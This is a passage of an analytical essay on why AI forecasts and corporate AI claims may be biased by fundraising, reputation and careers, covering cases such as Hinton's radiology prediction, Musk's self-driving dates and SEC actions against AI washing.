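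If the usual reward is a 0.2% rise in the share price, seven times that is 1.4%. A company that sells ten million shares at $20 raises $200 million. If a few sentences about AI raise the price by 1.4%, the company raises another $2.8 million.

This is the most direct evidence that AI talk rises when companies need investors' money, but it is limited. The poster doesn't report how much talk rose or how many offerings the test covered, and the July 2025 draft doesn't include the test. Few earnings calls fall within a week of a share sale, so a small number of companies could account for the result. The lack of hiring is also uninformative over such a short period, since no company can recruit an AI team in a week. A more informative test would check whether the staff arrive over the following year or two.

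The extra talk could have an innocent explanation. Companies often sell shares to fund an expensive project, and a company seeking $200 million for AI systems would naturally describe them to investors. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that companies with more AI-skilled staff are more likely to discuss AI, and that companies that discuss it later increase their research spending. The larger reward could be innocent too. Share prices usually fall when a company announces a share sale, partly because investors suspect that managers think the shares are overpriced. A good reason for needing the money should reduce that suspicion, so honest AI talk would be rewarded more at such a time.

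Ambitious plans can look like deception to outsiders. In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, Wen and Guo (2026) reviewed 400 mistakes made by their software for detecting AI washing. Young AI companies with ambitious but apparently sincere plans accounted for 41% of the false alarms, and most of these companies needed financing.

Comparing different financial events could separate exaggeration from honest plans:

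| Event | AI talk if managers want to influence the share price | AI talk if the company needs money for AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Company sells new shares | Rises | Rises |
| Company borrows by issuing bonds | Changes little | Rises |
| Large shareholder sells existing shares | Rises | Doesn't change |
| Company buys back its own shares | Falls | Doesn't change |

The third row is especially useful because the company receives nothing from the sale, so it has no new money to spend on AI. The fourth row tests for understatement. A company buying its own shares gets more of them for its money if the price is low, so its managers have a reason to play down its AI plans. Executives have a similar reason just before they receive share options, because the share price on the day the options are granted usually sets what they will later pay for the shares.

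Competition may also lead companies to make more AI claims, as those under pressure from rivals tend to exaggerate. Ju found that this effect was stronger when investors would fund the company cheaply and its shares were easy to trade. Both conditions make it easier to profit from a high share price, so pressure from rivals and the wish to raise money may reinforce each other.

### Forecasts around private funding rounds

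Private companies also have reasons to exaggerate when they raise money, and outsiders see much less of what they tell investors. Risk Management Magazine's *Criminally Overhyped* (2026) describes two cases. Regulators accused the founder of the recruitment company Joonko of misleading investors out of at least $21 million, partly with false testimonials about its technology. Prosecutors accused the former head of Nate, a shopping app, of trying to defraud investors of $40 million by claiming that the app was fully automated. Both accusations concern what a product could already do, whereas a forecast about 2030 is harder to show to be false while the company is raising money.

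To test whether fundraising affects AI forecasts, researchers could run an event study of the dates that company leaders predict. Before reading any of the leaders' statements, they would list every funding round at a chosen set of companies. Companies usually announce a round at its end, after weeks or months of negotiation, so a reasonable period to study would be the 120 days before the announcement, with 60 and 180 days as checks.

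Researchers would then collect all the dated forecasts they could find from these leaders, using the same search for every month. They should average the forecasts from each period instead of using only the earliest one. Leaders probably give more interviews when they want to attract investors, and the earliest date in a large collection tends to be earlier than the earliest in a small one. If a leader's stated dates vary randomly by about a year either way, for example, the earliest of ten will be about eight months earlier, on average, than the earliest of three, even if fundraising has no influence.

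The people who code the statements shouldn't know when the leader made them. An assistant would remove names, dates, product names and references to money, and turn "by 2027" into "within two years". The assistant might also have to reword phrases famous enough for coders to recognise. Two coders would separately record what the leader predicted, how the leader defined it, how soon it would happen and any probability. Forecasts of capability, adoption and social effects need separate analyses, because a leader who discusses chatbots in one month and unemployment in the next hasn't changed a forecast.

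The calculation would be:

predicted date = leader's usual date + calendar effect + (f × raising) + (m × release) + error

"Raising" equals one during the 120 days before a funding announcement, and "Release" equals one during the 30 days after the company launches a major model. Both are zero otherwise. If f, the coefficient on "Raising", is −0.5, leaders predict that AI milestones will arrive six months earlier while their company is raising money. The calendar effect controls for news that changes everyone's forecasts.

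The release term is necessary because companies often raise money soon after launching an impressive model. The model makes investors more willing to pay, and it may also give the company's leader a good reason to expect faster progress. If every funding round followed a release, no calculation could separate the effect of fundraising from the effect of the release. Researchers need some releases without a round nearby and some rounds without a recent release. They also need to account for unreleased models that leaders have seen.

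Google DeepMind could serve as a comparison because its parent company funds it, so it doesn't need to hold funding rounds. If the dates forecast by its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, move earlier in the same weeks as those of a leader who is raising money, public news is a likelier cause than fundraising.

Placebo dates would show how easily chance could produce the result. The researchers would move all the fundraising periods by the same random number of days, which keeps the spacing between rounds, then recalculate f. They would repeat this thousands of times. If the real f is more extreme than 95% of the placebo results, chance is an unlikely explanation.

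The biggest obstacle is the small number of funding rounds. If a leader's average forecast date varies by about a year from one period to the next for other reasons, comparing 12 fundraising periods with 12 ordinary ones could reliably detect only a shift of about 14 months or more. Detecting a six-month shift would take about 63 periods of each kind. No single frontier company has had that many funding rounds, so researchers would have to pool data from dozens of AI companies, including ones whose leaders rarely make the news.

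The same design works for people who gain from alarm or doubt. Many charities raise money at the end of the year, so researchers could check whether predictions by leaders of safety organisations give earlier dates for disasters when made in November and December than when made in spring. They could also check whether professional sceptics predict slow progress or a crash more confidently in the months before their books go on sale.

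### An illustration with Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced funding rounds of $3.5 billion on 3 March 2025 and $13 billion on 2 September 2025. Three of Amodei's forecasts from that year illustrate how the coding would work, but they are far too few for a test.

| When Amodei said it | Forecast | Nearest funding announcement | Most recent major model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | One to two months later | About three months earlier |
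| 10 March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | 7 days earlier | 14 days earlier |
| 28 May 2025 | Unemployment of 10–20% possible within one to five years | 86 days earlier | 6 days earlier |

The January forecast falls within the 120 days before the March round, as a critic would expect. The boldest short-term forecast, about code, came a week after Anthropic announced the round, which doesn't fit a simple story of hype for investors. It also came two weeks after the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was especially good at programming, so Amodei may have been reacting to that model's abilities.

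The May forecast came 97 days before the September announcement, so it counts as a fundraising statement with a 120-day window but not with a 60-day one. Researchers who chose the window after looking at the statements could get either answer. The three forecasts are also about different things, so they can't show whether Amodei's expectations moved earlier or later.

OpenAI's dates make it even harder to separate the effects of fundraising and technical progress. It released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. On 23 September, Altman published an essay saying that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days". On 2 October, the company announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. Either courting investors or having just seen a new method work could explain the essay. The next large round, of $40 billion, followed on 31 March 2025, exactly 180 days after the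 previous one. Researchers using a 180-day window would therefore count the whole time between the rounds as fundraising and have no ordinary period for comparison.

### Prospectuses and interviews

A company that goes public has to publish a prospectus for investors that describes its business and risks. Investors can sue over false statements in it, whereas a careless remark on a podcast carries much less risk. Comparing a leader's forecasts in the prospectus and in interviews would show whether they change when a false statement could lead to a lawsuit. SpaceX went public in June 2026, so researchers could compare its prospectus with what Musk told interviewers in the months before.

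The comparison should cover the same subject in interviews and in the prospectus, such as revenue in a particular year or the date when AI will be able to do a particular job. If Musk names an early date in interviews and there is none in the prospectus, that isn't necessarily a contradiction, because lawyers discourage companies from putting optional predictions in a prospectus. Prospectuses also list everything that could go wrong, so their gloomy tone doesn't show what managers privately expect. A conflict would be a specific interview claim that is contradicted in the prospectus, or a risk described as serious in the prospectus that the leader dismisses on stage.

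American rules also limit promotional statements by companies that are about to go public. Leaders may therefore make fewer forecasts before a stock market listing than before a private funding round, even if their views on AI have not changed, so an event study should analyse the two separately.

The chief executive of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, changed his claims about AI around the time of its stock market listing. Law360 reports that he admitted in mid-2025 that the company had "gone too far" in replacing customer service staff with AI, and that it began rehiring some people. Klarna went public that September, and its shares rose about 15% on the first day. Around the same time, he confirmed that its workforce would keep shrinking, to fewer than 2,000 people by 2030.

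Klarna's admission came months before the share sale, when a simple theory of hype would predict bolder claims. Klarna may have been honest, or it may have wanted to correct the record before investors could sue. The staffing forecast is specific enough to score in 2030, but a correct result wouldn't prove that AI had replaced the workers, because Klarna planned to shrink by not replacing people who left, which a company can do with or without AI.

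## What failed AI predictions cost the people who made them

A founder who exaggerates to raise money this year may pay for it when the promised date passes. If the likely cost is large enough, concern for reputation will keep forecasts honest without anyone having to enforce it. Exaggeration pays when:

gain now > w × t × c × loss if exposed

The expected cost of exaggerating a forecast is w × t × c times the cost of being exposed, where w is the chance that the wording is clear enough to prove wrong, t is the chance that the outcome arrives while the forecaster still cares, and c is the chance that the audience checks and minds. Suppose exaggeration brings in $10 million and exposure would cost $50 million. If w and t are 0.5 and c is 0.4, the expected cost is $5 million, so exaggeration pays. If c were 0.9, the expected cost would be $11.25 million and exaggeration would no longer pay.

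Forecasters have a lot of control over the consequences they face for failed predictions. They can choose a date 20 years away, announce a new date before the old one arrives, or say that something "could" happen, as Amodei did about unemployment.

Audiences often don't check how accurate forecasters have been. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?*, the economist Robin Hanson describes trying to sell companies internal prediction markets, in which employees forecast sales and completion dates. The companies usually believed that these forecasts would be cheap and more accurate, but didn't want them. A reporter also told him that a large media firm near Washington had abandoned a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. Hanson thinks people follow pundits largely for entertainment and to associate themselves with impressive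 people. His evidence is anecdotal, and he sells forecasting tools, so he has an interest in saying that companies neglect accuracy.

### Fame and accuracy

In the best-known study of experts' track records, the psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 experts and followed their predictions for about 20 years, according to Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that a typical question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts rated each outcome's likelihood from 0 to 10. The Journal of Accountancy gives the total as 82,361 forecasts.

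The experts did barely better than random guessing. Doctorates, long experience and access to classified information made almost no difference. Fame was the only consistent predictor of accuracy, and the more famous experts did worse, according to a Marquette Law School article.

Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident, they were right only about 70% of the time. Such forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.25, the same score the experts would have gotten by answering 50% every time. Answering 70% would have lowered it to 0.21.

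Tetlock explains the worse forecasts of famous experts as a selection effect: television producers usually choose an expert who confidently predicts a coup over one who thinks little will change. Fame itself doesn't necessarily make people worse at forecasting. These experts were forecasting politics and economics, so the result may not apply to AI. But if audiences had punished inaccuracy heavily, the famous experts should have been at least as accurate as the unknown ones.

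### Why a famous correct call can be a bad sign

Audiences that remember only successes may reward the wrong people. Denrell and Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can indicate poor judgement.

Suppose an extreme event occurs in one year out of ten. A careful forecaster predicts one only when the evidence is strong, which happens in 5% of years, and is right half the time. A reckless forecaster predicts one in a random half of years and is right a tenth of the time. In any given year, the careful forecaster has a 2.5% chance of correctly predicting an extreme event, and the reckless one has a 5% chance. If the two types are equally common, two-thirds of the people who have just correctly predicted an extreme event are reckless.

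Denrell and Fang found this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, a 2013 interview, Denrell said that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

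A critic on the site Daily Speculations objected that the survey data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005. That is a short time to observe rare events. The conclusion also depends on how good the evidence is. If the careful forecaster in the example could predict extreme events in 8% of years and be right 80% of the time, most forecasters with a spectacular success would be careful ones.

Forecasters who own no shares in AI companies have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. Someone who predicted in 2022 that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 may have understood the technology unusually well, or may have made many extreme predictions and got this one right by luck. Readers would need a full list of that person's predictions to tell which.

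### Forecasters paid for publicity

Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, explain why even forecasters who agree completely might publish different numbers. In their model, employers pay forecasters for accuracy and for the publicity that comes from being right when others are wrong. The expected wage for forecasting a value x is:

expected wage = base − s × (μ − x)² + b × P × f(x) / n(x)

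Here μ is the average outcome everyone expects, f(x) is the probability of x, n(x) is the number of people forecasting x, and P is the value of the publicity shared by everyone who forecast the right value. The employer chooses s, the penalty for inaccuracy, and b, the bonus for publicity. If b is zero, everyone forecasts μ.

Now suppose forecasters care only about publicity. A hundred of them all think that growth has a 60% chance of being 2% and a 20% chance each of being 1% or 3%. If they all say 2%, each can expect 0.6% of the publicity's value. Anyone who switches to 3% can expect 20% of it, because they won't have to share it if they are right. Others will switch too, until 60 forecasters say 2%, 20 say 1% and 20 say 3%. The public then sees forecasters disagree even though they all believe the same thing.

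To test the model, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of U.S. economic growth made by 129 firms between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent consultants to value publicity most and industrial companies, which use forecasts for planning, to value it least. The consultants' forecasts differed from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points, and the industrial companies' by 0.37. The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in these differences. Consultants may also have held more unusual views to begin with, but they have a reason to express such views because newspapers celebrate the most accurate forecaster and rarely name the worst.

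The consultants' forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. The desire for publicity can therefore distort individual forecasts without changing a group's average signed error, and the tests for bias described so far would not detect it. Researchers should also measure how far each AI forecaster's predictions are from the consensus, in either direction, and whether people who earn their living from newsletters, books and speaking fees are further from it than engineers are.

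In this model, a forecaster still has to be right occasionally. Laster and colleagues also consider a "Rolodex hypothesis", in which journalists who want an extreme view call the same permanent optimist or pessimist regardless of that person's record. Such a forecaster would lose more by adopting moderate views than by making wrong predictions.

### Careers of optimistic analysts

Employers have more reason than television audiences to check forecasts. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed about 12,000 stock analysts at roughly 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. Hong and Kubik couldn't see what the analysts earned, so they recorded moves between more and less prestigious houses instead.

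| Analyst's forecasts, compared with other analysts' | Move to a less prestigious house | Move to a more prestigious house |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely inaccurate | 62% more likely | |
| Extremely accurate | | 52% more likely |
| Mostly optimistic, at the same accuracy | 38% less likely | 90% more likely |

Inaccuracy hurt analysts' careers, but optimism helped them, and it improved their chances of promotion more than accuracy did. When analysts covered companies whose shares their employer was selling, accuracy mattered less to their careers and optimism mattered more. Accuracy also mattered less in the boom of 1996–2000 than in the preceding decade. Hong and Kubik mention Henry Blodget, whom Merrill Lynch hired after a more cautious analyst left. After the internet shares he had championed collapsed, the bank gave him Microsoft to cover, a highly coveted assignment.

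The Wall Street evidence is a warning for AI forecasting because analysts were unusually easy to hold accountable. Companies report earnings every quarter, in dollars, and every analyst's record is available. A forecast of AGI by 2030 may take years to resolve, and people may then argue over the definition. If employers forgave useful optimism on Wall Street, investors in an AI boom will probably forgive it too. Hong and Kubik also cite earlier research in which young analysts were more likely than older ones to leave the profession after inaccurate or bold forecasts. A missed date may therefore hurt an unknown researcher much more than a famous one.

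### When experts conceal what they know

People may also misreport their views to look well informed. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested this in a laboratory with balls that have a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. A reporter sees the shell, which may be a clue to the core, and tells an evaluator the shell's colour. The evaluator then sees the core and estimates the chance that the reporter's clue was good. Reporters earn more when this estimate is higher.

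The ball is equally likely to come from either of two urns. In the good urn, the shell's color always matches the core's, while in the bad urn the shell's color is unrelated to the core's. Everyone knows that blue cores are more common, and reporters who see an orange shell can lie and say blue.

The incentive to lie depends on how common blue is. If six cores in ten are blue, the good urn has four orange shells, all with orange cores, and the bad urn has five orange shells, two of them with orange cores. The chance that an orange shell has an orange core is 6/9, or 67%, so an honest report will probably look accurate. If eight cores in ten are blue, the chance is only 3/7, or 43%. An honest report will probably look wrong, so it's safer to say blue.

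Reporters were indeed more honest when the outcome was more uncertain, but they often misreported in both versions, even when honesty could have served them well. They learned to be honest when blue was only slightly more common and the evaluator was a computer that treated their reports as honest. Evaluators never properly learned to tell when reporters were lying. Bocconi University, where two of the researchers work, quotes Nunnari as advising evaluators to reward experts for how accurate they turn out to be.

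Meloso and colleagues point out that if evaluators never saw the core, a reporter would always want to say blue. Someone who forecasts AI in 2045 is in nearly the same position, since listeners will judge the forecast years before they see the outcome. The safest way to look well informed is to say what the audience already thinks likely, which may mean giving early dates to technology investors and late ones to a sceptic's subscribers.

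This seems to contradict Laster and colleagues, whose forecasters gain by standing out, but both incentives can exist. A salaried expert has reason to conform if they need their colleagues' respect, while a consultant who needs to be noticed has reason to make an unlikely prediction.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made a famous failed AI prediction at a conference in Toronto in 2016, when he was working for Google. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". According to The New Republic, he then added, "It might be 10 years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Hinton repeated the claim, again with the ten-year qualification, in a later interview that is copied in a forum on the radiology site AuntMinnie.

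Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists by 2021, or perhaps 2026, and advised hospitals to stop training them. He did not say how many radiologists would lose their jobs, but he compared them to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down.

Later versions of Hinton's prediction are stronger. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, leaves out the ten-year figure and gives the due date as 2021. Jensen Huang went further in September 2026, saying Hinton had predicted the complete replacement of radiologists within five years, according to *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

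The prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete failed badly as a jobs forecast. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active American radiologists grew by about 10% in ten years, and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, expanded its radiology staff by 55%, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

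These figures don't show whether AI reads scans better than people do. Demand for scans has grown as Americans have aged, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Radiologists also consult other doctors and perform procedures. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) describes systems that find abnormalities, measure tumours and in some cases draft interpretations, but warns that doctors still need to recognise when the machine is wrong. In the interview where he called Hinton's prediction absurdly wrong, Huang also said that AI can analyse images at a superhuman level. If he is right, the narrow version of the forecast has come true, though probably not within five years.

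In May 2025, Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. This correction is more than most forecasters offer, but it is only partly convincing, because advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if reading images is nearly the whole job.

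Hinton has not visibly lost positions or invitations because of the mistake. He later won the Turing Award and, in 2024, a Nobel Prize, but both were for research and don't show that anyone rewarded the forecast. A photograph in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) shows him addressing a briefing for American senators in September 2026, more than a year after the correction.

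Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists has hurt his credibility on extinction risk. Huang has repeatedly used it to dismiss Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10–20% chance of causing human extinction within decades, and *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports Huang's attack on forecasts of AI doom. The failed forecast is reasonable evidence that Hinton can be overconfident about how quickly a technical ability will change the world, but it is weak evidence about extinction.

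Hinton replied that he wasn't making a prediction and only wanted to convey that something terrible could really happen, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He said nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of overturning. His point about risk is fair, but his reply also makes it almost impossible to hold him accountable for the number.

Hinton's prediction may have harmed other people more than it harmed him. A trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic that his words were "consequential" and that the late 2010s were full of articles about the end of radiology. Any students who chose another specialty as a result missed out on a well-paid career. But the effect is easy to overstate. The headline of Jones's article pairs Hinton's advice with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists around San Francisco, but technologists take the scans, and Hinton was talking about the doctors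 who read them.

Hinton's error in 2016 favoured his employer, Google, which was investing heavily in deep learning. An enthusiast with no stake could have made the same mistake, and Hinton's warnings since leaving Google don't obviously help any company he works for.

### Musk's self-driving dates

Elon Musk has forecast self-driving Teslas for about a decade. The table shows some of his best-known dates.

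| When Musk said it | Forecast | Due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | End of 2017 | Drivers still had to supervise |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla had not shown such a drive |
| April 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxi service |
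| January 2022 | Full self-driving "safer than human" | End of 2022 | Drivers still had to supervise |

In the 73 months between the first and last of these statements, the due date moved 60 months later. That is a delay of 0.82 months for each month that passed, close to the 0.86 for his forecasts of superhuman AI. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with a small fleet and an employee in the front passenger seat of each car.

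Investors didn't visibly punish the missed dates. Ten days after the robotaxi forecast of April 2019, Tesla announced a sale of shares and convertible bonds that raised more than $2 billion. In 2020, when the million robotaxis failed to appear, the company's market value rose from about $76 billion to almost $670 billion. Rising car sales and Tesla's entry into the S&P 500 help explain the increase, and the shares might have risen even further if the robotaxis had arrived.

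An event study of the missed deadline wouldn't settle the question, because investors didn't learn of the failure on any particular day. It was already clear by the middle of 2020 that Tesla wouldn't have a million robotaxis by December. Investors do react to sudden disappointments. On 11 October 2024, the day after Musk presented a robotaxi prototype with few details about how the service would work, Tesla's shares fell by almost 9% while the wider market rose slightly.

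In November 2025, Tesla shareholders approved a pay package for Musk worth up to about $1 trillion. One of its targets is a million robotaxis in commercial operation, the number he had promised for 2020. Shareholders evidently still thought he was the best person to reach that target, or didn't want to risk losing him.

### Sceptics who named a limit

Yann LeCun predicted an unusually clear limit on text-only models in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun thought no text explained this, so even a text-only "GPT-5000" was "never going to learn about this". GPT-4, which OpenAI released 14 months later, could answer questions about situations like this.

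As a forecast of what a language model would be able to answer, LeCun's statement was much too pessimistic. He could argue that a correct answer isn't the same as understanding. The example was also famous by the time the model answered it, so discussions of it may have been in the training data. A claim that something will "never" happen can be proved wrong but not right, so sceptics who want credit for being right need to give dates.

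LeCun also faced no obvious penalty. Meta kept him as its chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025. In early 2026 investors put about $1 billion into his start-up, AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman, and valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money. They are backing his alternative to language models, so their returns depend on his general criticism of those models being right and very little on his prediction about the table.

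Two months after LeCun's interview, Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. AI has improved enormously since, but the title gives no date or measure of progress, and Marcus has argued that many later gains came from combining neural networks with other tools, as he had recommended. In May 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, he testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman. Senators who want a critic to balance a chief executive may not care much whether the critic's last essay proved correct.

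### Comparing matched forecasters

These four men are still prominent, but this doesn't prove that failed predictions don't harm careers. People remember Hinton's mistake partly because he is famous. A researcher who made an equally bad forecast in 2016 and then lost funding would not be on anyone's list of examples.

A proper test would start with forecasts, before anyone knows the outcomes, and follow everyone who made them. Researchers would pair forecasters with the same profession, seniority and previous press coverage who had made equally bold forecasts for the same year. For example, two robotics professors might each give an 80% chance to a different milestone by the end of 2027. If only one milestone happens, the pair can show what the miss cost:

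cost of a miss = change for the forecaster who was right − change for the forecaster who was wrong

The changes could be in grants, investment, job offers, invitations to testify or press coverage over the following two years. Matching optimists with optimists matters because optimists and sceptics have different audiences, and public interest in each may change for other reasons.

Articles about Hinton's prediction still appear every year, and many of them mock it. A simple count of press coverage would record even those as a benefit to him. Coders should separate articles that treat a person as an authority from articles that use them as an example of error.

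The test would need many pairs because coverage varies so much for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If those reasons make the change in coverage differ by a factor of about 2.7 between the two members of a typical pair, detecting a 20% loss of coverage would take about 160 pairs, and detecting a 50% loss would take fewer than 20.

Researchers could then check whether the penalty for a wrong prediction depends on the direction of the error. If investors forgive founders whose predicted dates were too early but abandon those whose dates were too late, founders have a lasting incentive to predict early dates. Donors to safety organisations and subscribers to sceptical newsletters may also forgive the errors that suit them.

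No well-known study measures how failed predictions affect AI forecasters' careers. The nearest equivalent is Hong and Kubik's research on stock analysts, which suggests that inaccurate forecasts hurt analysts' careers but that telling employers what they want to hear can offset the harm.

### Whether a late success makes up for a missed date

Defenders of people like Musk reply that leaders should be judged on what they build. Tesla shares bought on the day of the 2019 robotaxi forecast were worth about 13 times as much by the end of 2020, even though the forecast failed. An investor who had sold because of Musk's earlier missed dates would have lost out on that gain. Hanson adds that organisations often prefer overconfident managers, who push their teams harder when work falls behind and deliver more overall.

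This is a good reason to invest in such a leader, but it doesn't make the leader's next predicted date more reliable. Someone can be excellent at building cars and still consistently predict software milestones several years too early. Investors can back the company and add a few years to every date its chief executive gives.

A date meant to motivate engineers is a target, and a leader who announces it to the public as a forecast misleads people who don't share in the eventual success. Tesla's shareholders gained from the company's growth while they waited, but that growth didn't compensate drivers who paid thousands of dollars for self-driving software in 2016 and sold the car before it could drive itself.

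The defence is also harder to apply to people who build nothing, such as sceptics, because they have no product that could arrive late and make up for a failed forecast. Someone who warns of a disaster that doesn't happen may even claim success by saying the warning prevented it. That is sometimes true, but the claim is testable only if they said beforehand what they expected to happen if people ignored the warning and what they expected if people acted on it.

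## When a false or failed AI claim brings legal liability

Audiences and employers often forgive a forecast that misses its date, but American investors can sue, and regulators and prosecutors can bring cases. Lying to investors about what an AI product does today can lead to fines or prison, while a prediction that turns out wrong rarely does.

The main rule, Rule 10b-5, bans false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling shares and other securities. Investors who sue under it must show that the statement was false or misleading when the speaker made it and important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. They must also show that the speaker meant to deceive them or was extremely reckless. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, a forecast that it would counts as false or misleading only if it misrepresented something when it was made, such as what the speaker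 believed.

### One sentence, three legal rules

Suppose an insurer wants to tell investors about its AI system for settling claims.

| What the insurer tells investors | Legal category | When it could lose a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| "Our AI settles 90% of claims without human help." | Present fact | The real figure is 10%, and managers knew |
| "Our AI is revolutionising insurance." | Puffery | Almost never |
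| "We expect our AI to settle 90% of claims without human help by 2028, but regulators may insist on human review." | Forward-looking statement | The warning was inadequate, and the speaker knew the forecast was false |

Puffery, as Schroeder explains, is optimism so vague that no reasonable investor could rely on it. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a California judge considered it puffery when Tesla called its self-driving technology "absurdly safe" and "superhuman", because nobody could objectively verify those descriptions. Basnet and colleagues found that vague mentions of AI had no effect on companies' value, which gives this rule some support.

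In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour that protects companies making forward-looking statements. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, it applies in either of two main cases. The first is when the company labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. The second is when investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

Because either defense is enough, a company with good warnings may escape liability even for a forecast its chief executive didn't believe. The congressional report on the law, which the firm Paul, Weiss quotes, says courts "should not examine the state of mind" of the speaker when judging the warnings. To use this defense for a spoken forecast, the speaker must give a short warning and refer listeners to a document with the details. Companies routinely do this at the start of earnings calls. A chief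 executive who names a date on a podcast probably doesn't, and would have to rely on the other defense.

The safe harbour applies only to lawsuits by private parties, so it doesn't stop the SEC or prosecutors. It covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, which leaves out most private companies. It also excludes statements made in connection with an IPO or a takeover offer, and companies that courts or regulators have recently ordered to stop breaking the laws against securities fraud.

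The definition of "forward-looking" mostly concerns a company's own finances, plans and products. Musk's prediction that AI will do "anything digital" by the end of 2027 may not fit that definition, because the prediction is about AI in general. A court would probably treat it as an opinion, which can still be misleading if the speaker doesn't sincerely hold it or if it contains a false statement of fact. For example, "I believe we'll have AGI by 2028, because our model already does all our engineers' work" includes a factual claim about what the model does now.

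### Companies that invented their AI

Most government cases over AI washing concern claims about the present. In the first, the SEC (2024) accused two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, of advertising AI they didn't have or use as claimed. The table also includes later cases from a law firm's survey, *The First Real Test* (Quinn Emanuel, 2026), and one from *SEC Says AI Crypto Trading Bot Was $12M Ponzi Scheme* (Corso, 2026).

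| Who | Claim the government disputed | Outcome or latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to pick investments | Settled in March 2024 for $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | Settled in March 2024 for $175,000 |
| Former head of Kubient, an advertising technology company | Its AI stopped far more advertising fraud than rival products | Pleaded guilty; sentenced to a year and a day in prison |
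| Founder of Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed purchases without human help | Pleaded not guilty; court hearing set for 5 November 2026 |
| A Texas man | An AI bot would trade investors' cryptocurrency | SEC sued in May 2026 |

The Nate case is a better test than Kubient of the penalty for false AI claims alone, because prosecutors described the crime behind the Kubient prison sentence as accounting fraud. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the technology succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. Morris (2025) reported for Fortune that the government alleges contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand, and that the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent". According to the Justice Department, Saniger faces two charges, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first over AI claims to head towards trial instead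 of a settlement.

Prosecutors can prove such a case without knowing anything about the future of AI. They need the company's records, the founder's statements and evidence that he knew the two didn't match. The same is true of the case against Joonko's founder, whom both the SEC and prosecutors charged, according to GRIP's *SEC and SDNY signal eyes on AI-washing fraud*.

### A forecast that did lead to a penalty

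GenesisAI, a start-up that planned an online marketplace for AI services, is an exception. In December 2019 it showed investors a graph of revenue rising from zero to $250 million in 2024, more than 6,000 times the actual 2024 figure of about $40,000. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that when the company made the forecast, it had no agreements with customers and was still testing its marketplace. The SEC sued even though the graph carried a disclaimer that the forecast was "not guaranteed".

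The SEC accused GenesisAI and its founder, Archil Cheishvili, only of negligence. It argued that they should have known the forecast had no reasonable basis, and it didn't have to show that they disbelieved it. Negligence can therefore cover motivated belief as well as strategic misstatement. A founder who has sincerely convinced himself of a $250 million forecast may still be liable if no reasonable person with the same facts would have published it. The SEC also objected to claims about existing partnerships and a waiting list, so the case was not purely about forecasting.

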